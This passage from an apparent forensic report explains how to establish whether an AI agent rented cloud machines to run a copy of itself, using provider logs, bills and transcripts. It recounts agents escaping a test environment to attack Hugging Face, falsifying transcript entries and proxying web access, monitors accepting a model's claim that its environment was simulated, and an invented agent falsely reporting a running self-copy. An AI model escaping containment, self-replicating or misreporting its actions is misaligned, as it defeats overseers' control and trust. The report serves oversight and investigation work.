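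This is much better evidence of absence than the first scan, because it covered more than 3,000 times as many transcripts and found all four cases that Anthropic already knew about. But four cases are a small test, since a search that caught each incident only half the time would still catch all four about once in 16 attempts. The four also came from exercises built by the same outside company, so finding them is weak evidence that the search would recognise a different kind of incident. A small, harmless rental might not have been severe enough to count.

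A model that reviews transcripts may also treat what the agent wrote as true. Anthropic tested a separate group of monitors that read a model's reasoning. They missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the reasoning that the environment was simulated.

### Launches in a simulated cloud

The cloud is simulated in many evaluations. The agent's requests go to a mock service, a program that accepts them in the provider's format and sends back invented replies. Tools such as LocalStack and Moto imitate AWS in this way, and some evaluations have another language model write the replies. The agent can send a RunInstances request, receive an instance identifier and report that the machine is starting. The transcript looks like a record of a successful launch, but no provider allocated a machine.

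A simulated launch is evidence that the agent tried to rent a machine and could write a suitable request. It is much weaker evidence that the agent would have succeeded with a real provider, because a mock service may have no quotas, identity checks or GPU shortages.

The best way to tell a real launch from a simulated one is to look for the instance identifier in the provider's own log. If the investigator knows the account and region and searches within 90 days, a real AWS launch will very likely appear in the log, so finding nothing is strong evidence of a simulation. AWS also logs an identifier for each request, and if the agent's software saved it, the investigator can match the exact request.

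When the log has expired, the investigator has to rely on weaker clues:

- A mock service often runs at an address on the same computer or a private network. However, a real request can also pass through a local relay.
- LocalStack normally uses the account number 000000000000, and Moto uses 123456789012, which also appears in many of AWS's documentation examples.
- A genuine EC2 identifier contains only the digits 0 to 9 and the letters a to f after the "i-". A language model that invents one may include other letters.
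- Firewall records from the test environment may show whether any traffic went to the provider.
- A bill may list the machine, although a run of a few minutes could be hard to find without resource identifiers.

Some tests may combine real and simulated services, for example by letting the agent list the machines in a real account but simulating the launch. Finding a matching record for one request therefore doesn't show that the others were real.

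A launch may be real even if the test's designers meant it to be simulated. All four of Anthropic's incidents, including the PyPI case, happened in tests that were supposed to be cut off from the internet. If a test environment contains working cloud credentials, someone should check the account behind them, even when the designers believe every launch was simulated.

The agent's conclusion about whether its environment is real isn't reliable either. In one of the incidents, an internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet it could reach was real. It concluded that it was on a replica of the entire internet, although most of the evidence it had gathered pointed the other way. It later corrected this conclusion and stopped the attack.

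### Who can obtain the provider's records

A customer can usually read its own audit logs and bills without asking the provider. Anyone else needs the customer's consent or the legal authority to obtain them. The table lists the usual ways to get these records in the United States.

| Who wants the records | What they can usually obtain | How |
|---|---|---|
| The customer | Audit logs, bills and the contents of its own disks | Its own login, or a request to the provider's support staff |
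| An investigator working for the customer | The same records | A read-only login or an export from the customer |
| A party to a civil lawsuit | Account and usage records, but rarely the contents of files | A subpoena |
| Police or prosecutors | Name, address, connection times and means of payment | A subpoena |
| Police or prosecutors | Other account records, probably including audit logs | A court order |
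| Police or prosecutors | The contents of disks and messages | A search warrant |

The rules for police and prosecutors come mainly from the Stored Communications Act. To get a court order under the Act, they must present specific facts that give reasonable grounds to believe the records are relevant to a criminal investigation. A search warrant requires probable cause, which is a higher standard.

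These procedures can take longer than the records last. While US authorities apply for an order, they can send a request that requires the provider to preserve its existing records for 90 days, and they can renew it for another 90. A private investigator can send a similar request, but the provider may have no duty to comply unless a lawsuit is under way or likely.

If the provider is in another country, the police may have to go through that country's authorities, which can take months. Some governments have agreements that let their police send orders directly to US companies. From August 2026, the European Union's e-Evidence Regulation is due to let authorities in one member state order a provider in another to produce data, normally within ten days.

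Researchers and journalists usually need a company's consent to see its records. Anthropic's agreement with METR gives broad access. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and speak to employees, who may share confidential information. The agreement initially lasts eight weeks, and the two organisations can extend it. It covers only Anthropic's own records, so METR would still need a cloud provider's permission to read the records of somebody else's account.

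Anyone can report a suspicious machine to its provider. The provider may investigate and shut the machine down, but it will often refuse to say who rented it. A report or legal request is more useful if it includes an instance identifier, an account number or an IP address, with the exact time and time zone. Providers can search for those details much more easily than they can search for machines that an AI agent rented.

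## Joining the records in an investigation

AI agents sometimes claim access they don't have. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a hacking group, which it believed worked for the Chinese state, had used Claude for espionage. According to the report, Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes claimed to have credentials that did not work, so the hackers had to check its results. An investigator who reads "I launched a copy of myself" in a transcript should likewise compare that claim with records the agent did not write.

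Those records are kept in different systems and often belong to different companies. To join two of them, an investigator needs a detail that appears in both, such as an instance identifier, a credential or a time. The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 is a well-documented example of joining records, although its investigators were tracing an attack, not looking for a rented machine.

### Computing resources in the Hugging Face intrusion

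The agents got out of OpenAI's test environment while taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit known software flaws. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

The agents' base for the attack was a sandbox, an isolated environment for running code, hosted by the cloud company Modal. Wijk and colleagues explain that a Modal customer had rented it. Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, told Reuters that the customer had published an endpoint where anyone on the internet could run code, and that nobody had compromised Modal's own platform (quoted in Willison, 2026). From 9 July the agents ran commands in the sandbox and sent traffic through it.

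Modal had allocated the sandbox to its customer, so the agents don't seem to meet the authorship condition. That judgement would change if Modal started a new container for each code submission, because the agents' submissions would then have caused new allocations. Modal's record of container starts could show whether it did, but OpenAI's technical report on the incident doesn't include that record.

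An episode on 26 May looks more like a rental. Agents in another OpenAI research run found six exposed Hugging Face tokens and used one to set up a web proxy, a program that fetches web pages for another program. The proxy ran on a Space, Hugging Face's service for hosting small applications. According to OpenAI's table of events, the proxy was deployed at 20:49 UTC, first responded at 20:53 and was first used, for a Google search, at 20:54. At 21:08 agents used it to deploy a second proxy from another account, so the first must have worked for at least 15 minutes.

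Hugging Face allocated computing capacity for the proxy because an agent asked for it, and the agents could use the proxy. The allocation, authorship and control conditions are therefore all met, which isn't clearly true of any machine in the July attack. The Space may well have had room for a scaffold too. The purpose condition is not met, because the proxy was meant to give the agents access to the web, not to run a copy of them. The requests went through OpenAI's own web-access service, which logged them, and Hugging Face's records would presumably identify the token's owner. OpenAI says it has no evidence that this proxy was connected to the July intrusion.

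During the July attack, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's worker machines. On 12 July they also created two pods in two clusters connected to the one they had entered. A pod, the smallest unit that Kubernetes runs, normally goes on a machine the cluster already has, so the best record of it is the cluster's audit log. OpenAI's report doesn't describe either cluster adding a machine to make room.

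The agents also sent requests to Hugging Face's cloud provider. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, said the agent marked every "destructive" cloud request as a dry run (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). Those requests can't have allocated or deleted anything. But his remark may not cover launches, since creating a machine isn't obviously destructive. An investigator would have to search the provider's log for launch requests, with and without the dry-run flag, to find out whether the agents tried to rent anything.

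On 19 July, after the attack on Hugging Face had ended, agents created pods and load balancers in OpenAI's own cloud. OpenAI treats this as a separate chain of events. A load balancer spreads incoming traffic across several machines. Cloud providers supply load balancers on request and usually charge for them, so the agents did provision something, but a customer can't install a model on one. The table of events also lists a machine that the agents took over. Its identifier, i-0622056ec3e996a7c, has the format of an EC2 instance ID. Someone with access to OpenAI's account could look up that identifier in the launch log, and would probably find that OpenAI's own staff or software launched the machine.

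| Resource | Date in 2026 | Who caused the allocation | Where to look for a record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web proxy on a Hugging Face Space | 26 May | An agent | OpenAI's log of web requests; Hugging Face's record of the Space |
| Sandbox on Modal | From 9 July | A Modal customer, unless the agents' code started new containers | Modal's container records; logs in the sandbox |
| 41 worker machines | 11–13 July | Hugging Face | Hugging Face's platform logs |
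| Two pods | 12 July | Presumably Hugging Face, for the machines under them | The clusters' audit logs; OpenAI's transcripts |
| Load balancers in OpenAI's cloud | 19 July | An agent | The cloud provider's audit log and bill |

Neither OpenAI's technical report nor Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an agent copying weights or starting a model on any of these machines, though both contain wording that could be mistaken for this. Hugging Face mentions "self-migrating command-and-control", but command-and-control is the channel through which an attacker sends instructions, and moving it between public services doesn't require moving a model. OpenAI mentions removing copies of model checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model's weights, but these were OpenAI's own files, which its staff were securing after the attack.

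On 10 July agents also tried to create accounts, apparently on Hugging Face. OpenAI told Wijk and colleagues that it had not seen any of these attempts succeed.

### How Hugging Face rebuilt about 17,600 actions

At first, Hugging Face did not know whose agents had attacked it, so it could not begin with the agents' transcripts. While stopping the intrusion, its staff recovered some of the agents' logs from the Modal sandbox. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) summarizes what they did next, and Schneier (2026) reproduces that summary in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*.

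The agents had encrypted many of their payloads and split them into pieces. Hugging Face's staff used open-weight models, mainly GLM-5.2, to decode most of them. The staff then worked out which shell commands and test submissions the log entries represented, and compared these with Hugging Face's own logs from its worker machines, its API and a pod. An entry in the sandbox log is evidence that an agent sent a command, and a matching entry in Hugging Face's logs shows that the command reached its target.

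This work produced about 17,600 actions in about 6,280 groups between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, adds the daily totals to get 17,613. The count covers only what Hugging Face recovered, so the true number could be higher. HiddenLayer, a security company, describes the published accounts as reconstructions. The count is also a poor measure of the agents' computing power, since Forlini reports that most of the actions failed.

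The actions span 107 hours and 46 minutes and average 2.7 a minute. At that rate, an investigator who matches two logs only by time will often find several candidates for the same action, especially if the clocks differ by a minute. The text of the command and the machine it reached can narrow the choice.

Published times for the same event can also differ. Dubach reports that Hugging Face dates the first recovered root-level command in the outside sandbox, meaning one run with full control of the machine, to 04:01 UTC on 9 July. OpenAI's table lists the agents' first code execution there at 08:30 and the first confirmed root access at 11:34. The gaps are 4 hours 29 minutes and 7 hours 33 minutes, so a time zone mistake is unlikely. The two companies may have found different commands. OpenAI's table also lists agents sharing a method for getting into the sandbox at 03:32, which fits the earlier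 time. An investigator estimating how long the agents controlled the sandbox should report both companies' times until somebody compares the original entries.

The companies connected their investigations through details that both had found. On 20 July OpenAI discovered Hugging Face credentials among files from an outside storage account that its agents had used. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the intrusion. This match was only suggestive, because two unrelated attackers can find the same exposed credential. But Hugging Face had also found the same storage account and the hostname of OpenAI's internal package server. The hostname is a much stronger link than the credentials, because an unrelated attacker would have had little reason to use it.

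To check for gaps in the records, Wijk and colleagues picked 100 messages at random from the agents' message board and searched about 1,300 transcripts for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in those transcripts were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages. An investigator could use the same method on a cloud account by taking a random sample of launch entries and counting how many have a matching command in an agent's transcript or an engineer's command history.

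Their investigation also weakens the case for relying on transcripts alone. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, agents had falsified some entries, so the recorded command was not the one that ran. The cases they found were all small tests, but an investigator who looks up only the launches listed in a transcript could miss a hidden one. It is safer to start with every launch in the provider's log and look for an explanation of each.

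### A constructed case

The following case is invented. A company runs a coding agent on a server in its office, which has a 1 gigabit per second connection. The agent's model has 27 billion parameters, and its weights take up 54 GB. On 14 September 2026 an engineer asks the agent to measure how fast the company's speech-recognition program runs on a large GPU machine. At 17:30 UTC the agent reports that it has launched a copy of itself on AWS and that the copy "is running normally". The report contains no speed measurements.

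The company's log has four RunInstances entries for that afternoon, all in Oregon and all for the eight-GPU p5.48xlarge.

| Time (UTC) | Role | Request | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13:48:20 | `web-deploy` | One machine | `UnauthorizedOperation` |
| 13:52:07 | `gpu-test` | One machine, as a dry run | `DryRunOperation` |
| 13:53:31 | `gpu-test` | Two machines and no fewer | `VcpuLimitExceeded` |
| 14:01:41 | `gpu-test` | One machine | Accepted, with the identifier i-0a1b2c3d4e5f67890 |

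The four requests produced one machine. The role `web-deploy` did not permit the launch, so the caller switched to another role and checked its permissions. The company's quota was 192 virtual processors, enough for one p5.48xlarge but not two, so the caller then asked for one and got it. Either an engineer or an agent might have adapted to the errors this way.

A TerminateInstances entry at 14:13:00 lists the machine's previous state as running. The agent didn't choose when the machine stopped, because the request to terminate it came from `cost-guard`, a program the company uses to delete expensive machines that have no project label and have run for more than ten minutes.

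### Matching the call, the instance and the charge

The investigator starts with the instance identifier, which should appear in every record of the machine.

| Detail | Agent's transcript | Launch entry | Termination entry | Bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instance | i-0a1b2c3d4e5f67890 | The same | The same | The same |
| Machine type | p5.48xlarge | p5.48xlarge | Absent | USW2-BoxUsage:p5.48xlarge |
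| Time | 14:01:41 | 14:01:41 | 14:13:00 | The hour from 14:00 |
| Running time | Absent | Absent | Absent | 0.1833 hours |

The bill is consistent with the log. It shows 0.1833 hours, or 660 seconds, which is 19 seconds less than the 679 seconds between the launch and termination requests. AWS doesn't charge for an instance while it is pending, and 19 seconds is a plausible startup time. If the bill had shown 0.25 hours, the investigator would have needed to look for a mistake in matching the records or an unexplained period of use.

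Suppose the transcript had kept the launch command but not AWS's reply. The investigator could then match the command to a launch record only by time and machine type. If the company launches 20 machines at random times in an eight-hour day, the chance that an unrelated launch falls in a particular minute is about 4 per cent (20 ÷ 480). A match to the minute would therefore still be fairly good evidence, and a rare machine type would strengthen it. At a company that launches thousands of machines a day, the time alone would be almost useless.

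Each match provides evidence for only some of the six conditions. The bill helps show that compute was allocated and how long it ran, but only the transcript connects the launch to the agent.

### What could happen in 11 minutes

Moving the weights from the office would have taken most of the machine's life:

54 gigabytes × 8 = 432 gigabits

432 gigabits ÷ 1 gigabit per second = 432 seconds, or 7.2 minutes

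That leaves 3.8 minutes to boot the machine, load the weights into GPU memory and answer a request, even if the agent installed the inference server and its driver during the transfer.

Disk speed could decide whether this was possible. At one gigabyte a second, the server would read the 54 GB file in 54 seconds. A slow cloud disk that reads 125 megabytes a second would need another 7.2 minutes, more than the machine had. However, a machine of this size has a lot of ordinary memory, and the operating system may have kept the newly written file there, in which case the server could have read it much faster.

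The calculation also assumes that the agent sent the full file from the office. Other routes give very different answers.

| What went to the machine | Speed | Transfer time | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold of 1 MB | 1 gigabit a second | Less than a second | Almost 11 minutes |
| The model at half a byte per parameter, 13.5 GB | 1 gigabit a second | 1.8 minutes | 9.2 minutes |
| The model at 2 bytes per parameter, 54 GB | 1 gigabit a second | 7.2 minutes | 3.8 minutes |
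| The same 54 GB from a public hub | 10 gigabits a second | 0.7 minutes | 10.3 minutes |
| A 119 GB file | 1 gigabit a second | 15.9 minutes | None |

If the model is public, the agent could have downloaded it to the new machine without using the office connection. The office firewall records are of little use in checking for an upload because they contain only daily totals. Outgoing traffic on 14 September was 71 GB, which is enough to include the weights but normal for a weekday. A total of 40 GB would have ruled out an upload of the full file from the office.

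### Grading the six conditions

The investigator can give each condition one of four grades. A condition is shown if the records establish it and no reasonable alternative remains. It is supported if the evidence favours it but an alternative is still plausible. It is open if the records fit either answer, and refuted if a reliable record is incompatible with it.

Grading the provider's records separately makes it clear how much the company's own records add.

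| Condition | AWS log and bill alone | With the company's records | Reason for the final grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allocation | Shown | Shown | AWS returned an identifier, and both the termination entry and the bill indicate that the machine ran |
| Capacity | Shown | Shown | The GPUs had 640 GB of memory and the launch entry includes a 200 GB disk |
| Duration | Open | Open | A full copy from the office would have had 3.8 minutes to start and answer |
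| Authorship | Open | Shown | The transcript contains the launch command and AWS's reply |
| Control | Open | Supported | A key file in the agent's folder matches the login key in the launch entry, but no record of a login survives |
| Purpose | Open | Open | The engineer's task also called for a large GPU machine |

The capacity grade depends on which model the agent claims to have copied. The machine could hold the 27-billion-parameter model and a long working history many times over. If the agent had run on a 500-billion-parameter model at 2 bytes per parameter, the weights would have needed 1,000 GB, and the investigator could have refuted the claim that the copy fitted in this machine's GPU memory.

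If the agent copied only its scaffold, the duration condition would be at least supported, since 11 minutes is ample time to copy a few files and call a hosted model. This agent's model runs on the office server, so the copy would have needed a connection to it. The server's usage log should show whether any requests came from the new machine's address.

The agent reported at 17:30 that the copy was running normally, but AWS had terminated the machine more than three hours earlier, so that part of its report is false. The agent may have assumed that the machine was still there, or it may have invented the whole result. The error makes the rest of the report less credible, but it does not show that no copy ever ran.

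The investigator can't yet conclude that the agent obtained compute for a replica. The investigator can fairly report that the agent launched an eight-GPU machine that ran for 11 minutes, and that nobody has established what the machine was for or whether a copy had time to start.

### Other explanations for the launch

The engineer probably didn't launch the machine. The AWS log alone can't rule this out, because the engineer can also use `gpu-test`, and requests from the engineer's laptop and the agent's server leave the office through the same internet address. The transcript distinguishes them, because the scaffold labels the commands that the model wrote and saves AWS's reply to each one. The agent could have copied the machine's identifier into its transcript after somebody else's launch, but it would have needed to learn the identifier first, and the AWS log contains no request to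 list the account's machines between the launch and the transcript entry. The scaffold also saved the same AWS request identifier that appears in the log.

The records also count against a more tempting explanation, that a scheduled job made the launch. The company has a job that uses `gpu-test` to launch a p5.48xlarge every weekday at 14:00, less than two minutes before the launch in question. The scheduler's history shows that an engineer paused the job on 11 September and didn't restart it until the 15th. An investigator who had only the AWS log wouldn't see this and might well attribute the launch to the job. The job also uses a saved launch template, which doesn't appear in the log entry from 14:01:41.

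The hardest explanation to rule out is that the agent rented the large GPU machine for the speed test its user had requested, lost it when `cost-guard` deleted it, and then wrote a false report. The missing measurements fit this explanation, but they would also be missing if the agent had ignored the test and tried to copy itself.

The transcript doesn't show which workload ran. Just after the launch, the agent started a script called `deploy.sh` in the background. The scaffold keeps only the first 500 characters of a long command, so most of the script is missing. The surviving text sets a region and a file path, which either workload would need. The agent deleted the file at 14:20, and it might have done so to hide something or just to tidy up.

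The agent's transcript accounts for all four AWS requests, including the refusal and the quota failure. A separate intruder with a stolen credential is therefore unlikely, because the intruder's requests would have left AWS entries that didn't match the transcript. An outsider could still have influenced the agent by hiding instructions in a web page or document that it read (prompt injection). The agent would still have made the requests itself, but the company would have a different security problem. The AWS log, the bill and the list of commands would look the same in either case, so the investigator should read everything that entered the agent's context before its first request at 13:48.

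### Evidence still needed from the machine

The launch entry lists a second disk of 200 GB that AWS keeps after the machine terminates. The bill still shows a storage charge for that disk, so it probably still exists. The investigator should copy the disk before anyone deletes or reuses it, then attach the copy read-only to a separate machine.

| What the disk might contain | What it would establish |
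|---|---|
| A complete weight file with the same hash as the one in the office | The agent's weights reached the machine |
| Part of that file, last changed at 14:12 | The transfer was probably still going when the machine stopped, so that copy never ran |
| The scaffold, with the agent's instructions and notes | The machine held more than a bare model |
| The speech-recognition program and a list of timings | The machine did at least some of the engineer's task |
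| A login entry for the agent's key | Someone with the key connected to the machine |
| An inference-server entry for a finished load | The server had put a model into memory |
| An inference-server entry for a completed request, with a count of generated tokens | The model produced output |

An empty disk would not rule out that the weights had been on the machine. This type of machine also has fast local disks, which AWS erases at termination, and an agent might have put the weights there to save time. The last log entries could also be missing because the machine was terminated before the operating system wrote them to the surviving disk.

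Palisade's tests showed that even a complete weight file and a running server aren't enough to establish that a model ran. The investigator also needs the server's log of a completed request, or a record of the same exchange on another machine, most obviously the office server. If the office server's network log shows a connection to the new machine's address between 14:09 and 14:13, and a saved reply matches the time and length of an entry in the inference server's log, the two records together would be strong evidence that a model ran. The investigator could establish that it was the agent's own model only if the inference server's log also named the weight file it loaded and that file's hash matched the original's.
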